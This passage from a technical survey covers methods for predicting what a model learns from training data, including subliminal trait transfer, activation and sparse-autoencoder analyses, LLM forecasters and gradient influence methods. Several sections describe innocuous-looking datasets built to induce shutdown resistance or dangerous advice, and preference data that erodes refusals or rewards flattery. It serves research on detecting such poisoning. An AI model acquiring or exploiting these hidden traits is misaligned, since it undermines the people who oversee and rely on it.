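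A short calculation shows why the effect depends on a shared starting model. Let teacher and student both start from the parameters $\theta_0$. Suppose the teacher got its trait from one small step of gradient descent on a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, which shifted its parameters by $\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. The student now learns to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated prompts. Write $J$ for the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $J\Delta$, and one gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The student's loss on the trait then changes by approximately

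$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0) \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$$

which is never positive. Whatever the prompts are about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so the guarantee disappears. Real students take many steps and usually learn from sampled text, so the calculation explains the effect without proving that it will occur.

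A predictor that receives only the text, such as AirRep, cannot distinguish the two students, because the information needed to do so is in their starting parameters.

A predictor with access to the starting model can do better in principle. One of the methods that Ye and colleagues use to build datasets, logit-linear selection, scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{trait}, x) - \log p(y \mid x)$$

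where "trait" stands for an instruction to have the trait. Suppose the difference averages 0.02 over 1,000 responses. Nobody could see it in a single response, but the total is 20, which makes the dataset as a whole almost 500 million times more probable from a model with the trait. However, a statistical trace does not ensure that training will produce the behaviour. Ye and colleagues used the score to select one dataset for each of eight behaviours, and only four of the eight datasets passed their final test for the side effect.

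### Adding a dataset's average activation to the model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the existing model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They run every example of the new dataset through the model and record the activations at the last token. At each layer $l$ they average these over the $n$ examples:

$$h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

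They then ask the model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and add a multiple of this average to the activations $a^{(l)}$ that it computes while answering:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\, h^{(l)}$$

If a layer's activations are (1.0, 0.5), the dataset's average is (0.2, −0.1) and $\alpha = 2$, the new activations are (1.4, 0.3). The share of answers that name a panda is the predicted share for a model fine-tuned on the dataset. The method changes no parameters and is not trained on earlier runs.

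Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets that make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models had already removed the texts that seemed related to the favoured subject. Neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the data predicted any of the preferences. The table gives the share of answers that named the subject.

| Model and subject | Before tuning | Predicted | After tuning |
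|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for the panda and the United Kingdom are good. For Reagan the direction is right, but the predicted rise is about a seventh of the real one. The method also underestimated the rise for the panda data on a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where it predicted 23.2% and the tuned model reached 63.4%. From that prediction, a developer would expect more pandas, but not pandas in most answers.

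One reason is that the average contains no information about the amount of training. For Reagan with $\alpha = 1$, the prediction was 15.6% when averaging over four examples and 16.6% when averaging over 256. The real model trained on 8,747 examples, three times each. Only $\alpha$ could represent the strength of training, and the method doesn't tie it to the number of steps or the learning rate. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but someone who hasn't yet fine-tuned the model can't know which value will give it. Values that are too large also make the model produce nonsense.

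For New York City, even the predicted direction of change is wrong. Fine-tuning on an ordinary dataset with no hidden preference also cut the city's share of answers, from 75.8% to 0.8%. The drop therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, and a dataset's average activation would not reflect that.

The predictions for unsafe answers show a similar weakness. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of a set of hostile prompts before tuning. The method correctly predicted that this rate would rise after tuning on each of four datasets, two of instructions and two of computer code. But it predicted higher rates for the instruction datasets than for the code datasets, and the code datasets actually led to higher rates. The rank correlation between predicted and real rates was −0.6. Four datasets are too few to conclude that the ranking is worse than chance, but the results give no reason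 to use the method to choose between datasets.

The method does use less compute than fine-tuning. For the panda data, a prediction took 449 GPU-seconds on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 for tuning the model (82% less), and 708 on Gemma-3-12b, compared with 7,371 (90% less). It may be a reasonable choice for someone who only wants a warning that a dataset deserves a closer look.

### Preference data seen through a model's features

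Averaging over a whole dataset also hides effects that come from only some of its examples. The interpretability company Goodfire works at a finer level, using preference data to compare the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents the method for a general audience, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

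They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. In theory, training of this kind turns the original model $\pi_0$ into

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply and $\beta$ limits how far the model may move. If two responses start out equally probable, their rewards differ by 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the better one ends up $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable. The reward depends on everything that separates chosen from rejected responses. If the chosen ones contain more tables, the model will write more tables, whether or not anyone wanted them.

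To find these differences, Bhalla and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active features from a large collection, and many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts. They group features that tend to be active together. For preference pair $i$ and a group of features $R_m$, the score is

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|}\sum_{g \in R_m}\big(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in chosen}] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in rejected}]\big)$$

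If the chosen response activates three of a group's four features and the rejected response activates one, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A positive average score over the dataset means the method predicts that training will strengthen the concept. This rule is not fitted to the results of training runs. The autoencoder learns from general text and conversations, and the prediction assumes that training moves a model towards whatever the chosen responses have more of.

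Bhalla and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open collection of about 260,000 preference pairs. They sampled answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and measured how much more or less active each group of features had become. Across the groups, the predicted and real changes had an R² of 0.9. This figure measures fit across groups of features, not the share of behaviours predicted correctly. It covers one model trained on one dataset, so it doesn't show how accuracy varies between datasets. The prompts also came from the training data, and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements.

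For predictions about how the model responds to particular kinds of prompt, such as questions about physics, the R² was 0.58. Goodfire's page gives only the 0.9, although the lower figure is more relevant to several of the surprises it describes. The groups of prompts behind these predictions often make up about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs in Dolci, which Bhalla and colleagues suggest is often too few to change the model noticeably.

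Tracing a prediction back to examples takes a further step. The method sorts the preference pairs into topics according to which features appear in either response, without regard to which response was the chosen one. For topic $B_k$ and feature group $R_m$ it then computes

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}$$

The method subtracts the average outside the topic because chosen responses may activate more features in every topic, for instance by being longer. A large $\Delta_{k,m}$ identifies a topic whose pairs reward the concept unusually strongly, and the user can read those pairs. To filter out chance results, the method keeps only topic-concept combinations whose $\Delta_{k,m}$ has the same sign in both halves of the data.

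Goodfire used this method to find pairs in which a user presents a harmful request as part of a fictional story, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. It predicted that DPO on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, and standard safety benchmarks, which do not depend on the autoencoder, confirmed this. Other pairs rewarded long lists of links on sensitive subjects, and the trained model produced more links, almost all of them invented. A third group rewarded praise for users' nonsensical ideas about physics. Scores on general flattery tests hardly changed after training, so a developer who relied on them would have missed this problem.

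A high score suggests that a topic causes the behaviour but doesn't prove it. A better test is to cancel the topic's influence on training and check whether the behaviour disappears. This mostly worked for the safeguards. Bhalla and colleagues subtracted a multiple of a concept's score from the reward, and this was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They also tried to suppress four behaviours tied to particular prompts, including the invented links and the praise for bad physics. The best intervention reduced these behaviours on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links.

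Bhalla and colleagues attribute such failures to their assumption that concepts contribute to the reward independently. When they trained against a single formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too.

### Language models as forecasters

Goodfire argues that a language model's prediction of what another model will learn from a dataset is a guess, while the other model's activations allow a direct measurement. But a language model can make this prediction without access to the other model's internals, and it may have learned a good deal about training from published papers and logs.

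*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of training curves on 682 real runs of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The forecasters received the first 20% of each run's curve, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest of the curve. The skill score is one minus the forecast's error divided by the error of repeating the last observed value. If the forecast is off by 0.034 on average and repeating the last value is off by 0.10, the skill is 1 − 0.034/0.10 = 0.66. A negative skill means that repeating the last value would have been more accurate.

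GPT-5.6 Sol reached a skill of 0.66 on the loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning, compared with 0.62 for the best curve-fitting program, which had no information about the experiments. The language models had a clearer advantage on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter 0.13. On runs that individual users had posted online, often with sparse logs, Claude Opus 5 fell to 0.31 and the curve fitter to 0.07. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

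These forecasts start a fifth of the way through training, and the early part of a loss curve already reveals much of the result. Adding the description and code did not consistently improve the forecasts of loss curves. Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing forecasts from the plan alone in 72 small runs of their own. Half of these runs froze the model's embeddings from step 150 onwards, after the observed part had ended. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs with and without freezing. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116. These results are impressive, but all 36 pairs test the same change under different settings and seeds, so the correct orderings are closer to one correct judgement than to 36.

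Records of other runs helped more than extra reasoning or tools. When Zhao and colleagues put the complete curves of three similar past runs in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. They also fine-tuned a nine-billion-parameter model on up to 8,727 public runs. The result is a learned simulator that takes text as part of its input. It matched the best general models on pre-training and fine-tuning, with skills of 0.73 and 0.71, but its skill on reinforcement learning was −0.32.

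Predicting side effects from the data is a different task, and Ye and colleagues built a large test for it. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour. The datasets cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies.

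They then showed 64 of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Many datasets produce several, so a random guess was right 50% of the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. But 67% of the datasets make a model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. If only the behaviour that a dataset was designed to produce counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. It still beat the researchers, but 86% overstates how well it identifies a specific side effect.

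Most of these side effects are not tied to one starting model. Ye and colleagues searched with a small Qwen model, and 72% of the datasets also produced the behaviour in all five other models, two of them from the Llama family. A predictor that reads only the data might catch those. But among datasets whose intended behaviour none of three language models identified, only 53% carried over to all five, compared with 84% of those that the language models identified. So the effects that are hardest to forecast from text also depend most on the starting model. Chance plays a part too, since some datasets did not reproduce their side effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again.

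Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, combined a language model's reading with what a simulator learns from past runs. They asked whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase one of 16 failures, such as flattery or deception. Their forecast is a logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \sigma\big(w_0 + w_1\,\alpha + w_2\,\gamma + w_3\,B + w_4\,b\big)$$

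Here $\alpha$ is how often the failure appeared in the fitting runs, and $\gamma$ is a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset encourages the failure. $B$ is the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures, and $b$ is the model's rate of the failure before fine-tuning. The weights come from fine-tuning runs of 12 weaker models, and the test used five stronger models and datasets that the fitting runs had not included.

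The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the chance that a case where the failure appeared gets a higher forecast than a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The regression scored 0.801, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that forecast directly and 0.682 for an open model fine-tuned on the task. Even a modest number of recorded outcomes seems to make a language model's reading much more useful.

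Nearly all the weight in the fitted regression is on $B$, so the forecast mostly separates generally harmful datasets from the rest and is less useful for identifying which failure will appear. Only $b$ is measured on the particular model, and Chen and colleagues found it to be a weak signal. The regression could therefore hardly predict a trait that passes to one model and not to another.

Their labels are also narrow. Chen and colleagues measured each failure by how often a model picked the bad answer to multiple-choice questions, which does not always match how the model behaves in conversation. When they used their ratings to flag and remove examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on these questions, but an audit based on open-ended conversations found little advantage over keeping all the data.

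## What simulators cost, compared with computing influence from gradients

Records of past runs improve most of the predictions described so far, but someone has to carry out the runs. The total compute behind a simulator is

$$C = R\,c + F + Q\,q$$

Here $R$ is the number of fitting runs, $c$ the compute per run, $F$ the compute for fitting the predictor to the runs' results, $Q$ the number of queries and $q$ the compute per query. A query can be a new target, a proposed training set or a training example to score. Methods that compute influence from gradients need no fitting runs, so their $R$ is zero, but their $q$ is usually much larger than a simulator's.

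### What each design pays for

| Design | Real runs | Compute, or size of the runs | To add a target | To add a training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels, CIFAR-10 | 300,000 | About 1,400 GPU-hours | Test every trained model, fit one regression | New runs |
| Simfluence | 32 per setting | Fine-tuning models with about three billion parameters | Measure its loss throughout the runs, fit one regression | New runs |
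| GPTfluence | 352 | Fine-tuning models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters | One embedding | One embedding |
| AirRep | 10,000 | About 200 GPU-hours, including the fit | One embedding | One embedding |
| Olmix | 128 | Training proxies with 30 million parameters | Test every proxy, fit one regression | Nothing, unless it comes from a new source |
| STRIDE | None | 9.9 hours for a model with 1.38 billion parameters | Forward passes, one regression | Learn the adjustments again |

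Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on an A100, a data-centre GPU, for a total of 5.1 million seconds, or about 1,400 GPU-hours. A machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 networks a day and finish in seven and a half days. The same networks served 60,000 targets (every test image and every training image), so the average was about 85 seconds per target. But studying a single image would still take all 1,400 GPU-hours.

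That figure covers only the half-size subsets. To compare subset fractions, the researchers also trained 1.5 million networks on a tenth of the pool, 750,000 on a fifth and 600,000 on three quarters. If training time is proportional to subset size, the whole CIFAR-10 study took about 8,500 A100-hours. The researchers also had to fit 60,000 regressions, each with 50,000 weights to estimate from up to 300,000 runs. Most standard programs needed too much memory or time, so they wrote their own.

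For language models, the compute for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Developers usually give larger models proportionally more tokens, so a model twice as large takes about four times the compute. In experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, the largest models had 19 times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 370 times the compute.

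A datamodel needs more training runs when more examples matter to a target. Simfluence needs at least two recorded steps per training example, and Olmix needs about three runs per data source. AirRep and GPTfluence need no new runs for new text if their predictions generalize to it, but GPTfluence's mostly did not.

New targets require little extra work only if the trained models still exist. AirRep's 10,000 fine-tuned copies have half a billion parameters each, so storing them at two bytes per parameter would take about 10 terabytes. Simfluence would require storing a copy after every training step. In practice, researchers choose the targets first, record the results during the runs and discard the models, so they have to repeat the runs if they forgot a target.

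### Fewer measurements and smaller models

For simulators that predict whole loss trajectories, measuring the targets can take more compute than training. Suppose each batch has four examples and there are 100 targets of similar length. Training on an example takes about three times the compute of a forward pass, so each step takes as much compute as 12 forward passes, and measuring the targets after it takes another 100. Measuring them only after every tenth step reduces the average from 112 forward passes per step to 22, or by 80%. GPTfluence saved almost 90% of its data-collection time this way, with little loss of accuracy.

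AirRep measures its targets only once per run, but it has 10,000 of them. By the same rough count, training one copy for two epochs on 1,000 texts takes as much compute as 6,000 forward passes, and measuring the targets takes another 10,000. Sun and colleagues report that training all the copies took about 20 hours on eight A100s. If that figure leaves out the measurements, producing the labels could take more than twice as long.

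Doing the runs on smaller models also saves compute. Khaddaj and colleagues tested how small the models can be by training language models of several sizes on ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and data-selection methods had picked the other four. They then compared the small models' losses on six test sets with those of 760-million-parameter models.

Proxies with 57 million parameters took 175 times less compute than the large models, and their losses generally correlated strongly with those of the large models. Proxies with 40 million parameters took 370 times less compute. Their losses still correlated strongly on four of the test sets, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of questions with short factual answers. On the multiple-choice tests HellaSwag and COPA, some proxies did no better than guessing, but their losses still tracked those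 of the large models.

But ten datasets from such different origins are a fairly easy test. A proxy that correctly ranks Wikipedia against another source may still fail to distinguish between two ways of filtering the same web pages. Agreement was also weaker on single questions than on averages. The 57-million-parameter proxies tracked the large models on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions, but less well on individual SQuAD questions.

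For the influence of single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues' evidence comes from image classifiers. They computed influence scores on small networks and used them to predict the results of much larger ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies a thousand times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it dropped sharply only when the proxies were smaller still. But even 0.21 is a low score, and they acknowledge that a more accurate method might lose more from switching to a proxy. AirRep's transfer from half a billion to seven billion parameters is further evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones, at least in fine-tuning.

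### Spreading the fitting cost over many queries

A simulator with a high fixed cost and fast predictions pays off once it has answered enough queries. Suppose fitting takes $F$ GPU-hours, the simulator then scores $v_A$ training examples per hour, and a gradient method scores $v_G$ per hour without any fitting. The two take the same total time when the number of examples is

$$n^* = \frac{F}{1/v_G - 1/v_A}$$

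Sun and colleagues compared the GPU time needed by AirRep and the smaller version of LoGra. They used a reduced AirRep, fitted to fine-tuning runs on about 100,000 examples in total, because that was enough to make it more accurate than LoGra. Each method needed 5.6 GPU-hours to process 475,000 examples, but almost all of AirRep's time went into fitting. With 24 GPU-hours, LoGra could process about two million examples and AirRep over 100 million.

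These figures imply that LoGra scores about 85,000 examples per GPU-hour and AirRep more than five million. But the full AirRep first took about 200 GPU-hours to build, about 160 for its 10,000 runs and another 40 for the fit. With $F$ = 200, the formula gives a break-even point of about 17 million examples.

Both break-even points are well above the size of any of the four datasets in Sun and colleagues' evaluation, the largest of which has about 252,000 training examples, so fitting AirRep from scratch for just one of them would have taken longer than using LoGra. AirRep saves compute when people reuse it. Sun and colleagues call refitting from scratch the worst case, since their fitted encoder also worked on new datasets and larger models. LoGra's results are partly reusable too, because users can store the training examples' compressed gradients and compare them with new targets later.

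When Sun and colleagues used LoGra and LESS to choose 1,000 training examples for each task in FLAN, the selection took longer than training the model on the full data.

### Computing the weights instead of learning them

TRAK (Park et al., 2023) computes the weights of a linear datamodel from a few trained models, without fitting them by regression. It treats each model's output as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, which turns the network into a kind of regression for which influence functions have a simple form. Random projections shorten the gradients, and averaging over several models makes the scores more accurate. With $k$ models, $N$ training examples and $n$ targets, TRAK needs $k(N + n)$ gradients. This takes far less compute than training hundreds of thousands of models, but the scores are only rough.

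MAGIC, the 2025 method of Ilyas and Engstrom, avoids TRAK's approximation. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 means normal use and 0 means removal. Let $f(w)$ be the target's loss after training with these weights. MAGIC's prediction is

$$\hat f(w) = f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}(\mathbf{1})\,(w_i - 1)$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ means that every weight is 1. The derivatives run through the whole of training. The calculation begins with the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the final parameters and then goes backwards one step at a time. At each step, it reloads the model and the batch, works out how the weight of each example in the batch affected the target through that step, and converts the gradient into one for the parameters before the step. An example's derivative is the sum of its contributions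 from all the steps that used it. Storing the model at every step would take too much space, so the algorithm keeps only a few copies and recomputes the rest.

A model with one parameter $\theta$ shows what the derivatives do and do not capture. It starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step uses example 1, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 1)^2$, and the second uses example 2, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta - 3)^2$. If the target is simply the final value of $\theta$, then

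$$f(w) = 0.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 - 0.25\,w_1 w_2$$

Normal training ends at 1.75, where the derivatives are 0.25 for example 1 and 1.25 for example 2.

| Removed | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Example 2 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Both | −1.50 | −1.75 |

The prediction misses the interaction between the two examples. In a real network, removing even one example can change the loss nonlinearly, but the error is usually small when the change to the data is small.

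When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 on instruction tuning of the language model Gemma-2B. The competing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC (an influence-function method that approximates the Hessian efficiently), reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. The test held all randomness fixed, which favors MAGIC over TRAK, which was designed to predict averages over seeds.

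However, each target needs its own pass, which takes three to five times the compute of training the model. On CIFAR-10, a pass took about 15 minutes on an A100. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for one target, but hardly any longer for many targets than for one. The table combines these figures with those for datamodels, in A100-hours, but leaves out the time for the datamodels' regressions.

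| Number of targets | MAGIC | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 5–25 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 25 | 5–25 | 1,400 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 6–30 | 1,400 |

MAGIC takes the least compute when there are fewer than about 20 to 100 targets. It takes more than datamodels beyond about 5,700 targets. TRAK takes by far the least for large numbers of targets, but it is much less accurate. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different training code and because datamodels predict average behaviour from half-size subsets.

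MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the weights must not change the derivatives abruptly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution from there, although the data used in those first steps then gets no score.

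### Fewer passes than targets

MAGIC needs more compute for each additional target. Sketched metadifferentiation, introduced by Chen and colleagues in September 2026, addresses this by measuring weighted combinations of targets. The table shows the LDS for 500 targets with 1% of the data removed. SPELL is the version of the method designed for the LDS.

| Method | Passes | CIFAR-10 | Simple stories |
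|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| Random combinations | 100 | 0.357 | 0.454 |
| 100 of the targets themselves | 100 | 0.341 | 0.412 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |

SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's accuracy with a fifth of the passes. Compute falls by less than a factor of five because each pass on a combination needs an additional calculation through the run.

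The row for 100 of the targets themselves shows why sketching is hard. Those 100 targets get exact scores. If they have MAGIC's average LDS of 0.909, the other 400 must average only about 0.20 on CIFAR-10, so the influences on one photograph are of little use for predicting the influences on another. Even near-ideal combinations, which Chen and colleagues computed from the full set of exact influences, raised the LDS on CIFAR-10 only to 0.519, and nobody would have that full set in practice.

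How well MAGE performs depends heavily on the measure. It aims to minimise total squared error, so it favours targets with large influences. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its relative error was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.343, below that of random combinations.

### Errors that build up along the run

MAGIC's derivatives are exact, but the linear prediction made from them can still be wrong, especially over a long run. Lee and colleagues traced the overflow in their full training run to a gradient that grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, this growth compounds to a factor between $10^{53}$ and $10^{66}$, which exceeds the largest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about $10^{38}$. As a result, the scores of 44.7% of the text blocks were infinite or undefined.

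Predictions failed long before the numbers overflowed. For the smaller model, the LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99 in training windows with large batches, but −0.08 in a window of 400 steps. The longer windows also had smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

Formulas that assume plain gradient descent add further error when a model trains with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, so removing an example changes that estimate as well as the gradient.

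Deng and colleagues measured how much modelling AdamW helps at different learning rates. The table shows the rank correlations between the predicted and real effects of removing an example from one training step.

| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent assumed | AdamW modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
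| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Modelling AdamW helps in every row, but the correlation for Llama remains low at the higher learning rate. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the remaining error without retraining. The estimate's rank correlation with the real error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so users can at least tell which scores to distrust.

### Accuracy for a fixed amount of hardware

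Most comparisons of gradient methods use different models and machines. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods in *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, on a single recent data-centre GPU, the B200. They trained three language models for 16 steps on 512 short texts, then retrained each one 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and real effects on 64 targets, and the time taken to score all 64.

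| Method | GPT-2, 124M parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | OLMo 3, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.833 in 1,265 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, all gradient entries | 0.845 in 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 in 28 s | 0.639 in 103 s | 0.633 in 170 s |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 in 10 s | 0.526 in 51 s | 0.437 in 73 s |
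| EK-FAC, shortened gradients | 0.699 in 15 s | 0.420 in 50 s | 0.303 in 126 s |

AdamW-influence is the corrected method of Deng and colleagues. Its faster versions use randomly selected gradient entries and average the scores over ten selections. On GPT-2, the version with the larger selection was 45 times as fast as MAGIC and kept most of its accuracy. It also worked on the seven-billion-parameter model, where MAGIC ran out of memory.

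In an experiment this small, retraining is a practical alternative to gradient methods. Retraining once without a given text shows that text's effect on every target, so 512 retrainings would give exact answers for all 512 texts. If a MAGIC pass takes as much compute as three to five training runs, 64 targets take the compute of 192 to 320 runs, and beyond about 100 to 170 targets, retraining would take less compute. Gradient methods are most useful when the training set is much larger than the number of targets.

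Simpler gradient methods can run on very large models. Liu and colleagues used their library to run EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, at 5.6 training sequences per second on four H200 GPUs. At that rate, a million sequences of 512 tokens would take about 50 hours. However, they tested accuracy only up to seven billion parameters, where EK-FAC's correlation with real effects was already low.

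### Interactions in a gradient formula

Ordinary influence functions add up the effects of single examples, so they have the same trouble with redundant data as a linear datamodel. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) is one attempt to correct this. Sun and colleagues derive a correction of this kind from the next term in the expansion:

$$f(x, S) = \phi(x)\cdot\sum_{i \in S}\big(c_1 + c_2\,\alpha_i\big)\,\phi(z_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \phi(z_i)\cdot\sum_{j \in S}\phi(z_j)$$

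Here $\phi$ is an example's gradient, corrected for the curvature of the loss, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. When $c_2 = 0$, the formula is the usual sum. The number $\alpha_i$ measures how similar example $i$ is to the group as a whole, so examples that resemble the rest of the group get more weight.

If two near-copies have $\phi = 0.3$ each, the target has $\phi = 1$, and both constants equal 1, then removing one copy gives $\alpha = 0.09$ and an effect of 0.3 × 1.09 = 0.327. Removing both gives $\alpha = 0.18$ for each and a joint effect of 0.6 × 1.18 = 0.708, more than twice the effect of removing one. The joint effect should be more than double, because when only one copy is removed, the other partly makes up for its loss. When the data is strongly redundant, later terms also matter, and Sun and colleagues give a rule for computing them.

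The correction takes little extra compute because it uses only products of gradients already computed. But it still assumes that training ended at a minimum and that the curvature of the loss does not change as the parameters move. A simulator can learn interactions without these assumptions if its fitting runs include enough of the relevant combinations.

### When each route makes sense

Computing influence is clearly better than fitting a simulator when there is one finished run and a handful of targets. MAGIC needs a few training runs' worth of compute per target, and even 20 fitting runs would take more than that for one target. This assumes that the run was short and exactly repeatable, and that the model fits in memory. Otherwise, a version of AdamW-influence that uses selected gradient entries seems the best compromise.

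Methods that share most of their computation between targets become more attractive as the number of targets grows. The gradient methods that do this are approximate, but they need far less preparation than datamodels. Fitting a simulator is easier to justify when thousands of targets share one pool of examples, or when the same predictor will be used for years or on many datasets, as AirRep might be.

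Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's online service may see only its losses and answers, which are enough to fit a datamodel or Simfluence. The customer could also compute gradients on a small open model and hope that they carry over to the fine-tuned one, which is often reasonable given the results of Khaddaj and colleagues.

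Simulators have an advantage when the change to the data is large. MAGIC's derivatives describe small changes to the original training set, and in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen and colleagues its LDS fell from 0.909 with 1% of the data removed to 0.778 with 5% removed. On the stories it stayed above 0.99, so the drop depends on the task. Lee and colleagues removed all the worked arithmetic examples, about an eighth of the training blocks, and trained for eight passes over the data. The model then solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after removing the same number of random blocks. Yet the average influence score of worked examples in short windows had been close to zero, because helpful and harmful scores nearly cancelled out, so adding up the scores would have predicted almost no effect. A simulator fitted to runs with and without whole categories of data would have had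 examples of such changes to learn from.

A gradient method can't directly use a target without a derivative, such as benchmark accuracy or the rate of misaligned answers. It has to substitute something like the loss on a reference answer, which may not track the target. A simulator doesn't need a substitute, but it does need training runs in which the metric varies, and a rare behaviour may require many of them.

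## How far the accuracy figures can be trusted

The choice between simulators and gradient methods depends largely on accuracy figures such as the final-step Spearman correlation and the LDS. These measure different abilities, and a good score on either may be little help in predicting what happens when a developer removes the examples a method picked out.

### Hard test examples stay hard

If some test examples have a high loss no matter what the model trains on, a predictor can get a high final-step Spearman correlation without using the training data.

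The GPTfluence experiments suggest that a method can score well without capturing the effects of the training data. Liu and colleagues tested three gradient methods, two versions of TracIn-CP and a plain product of gradients called Grad-Dot, on German–English translation with Pythia models. The three methods tied at each model size, with rank correlations of 0.963 at 410 million parameters, 0.981 at one billion and 0.997 at 2.8 billion. On film reviews, however, they scored about −0.09 with the 410-million-parameter model. They are unlikely to have captured the effects of the training data almost perfectly for translation and not at all for film reviews. More likely, the real initial losses from which every simulation starts already put the translation sentences in almost the right order.

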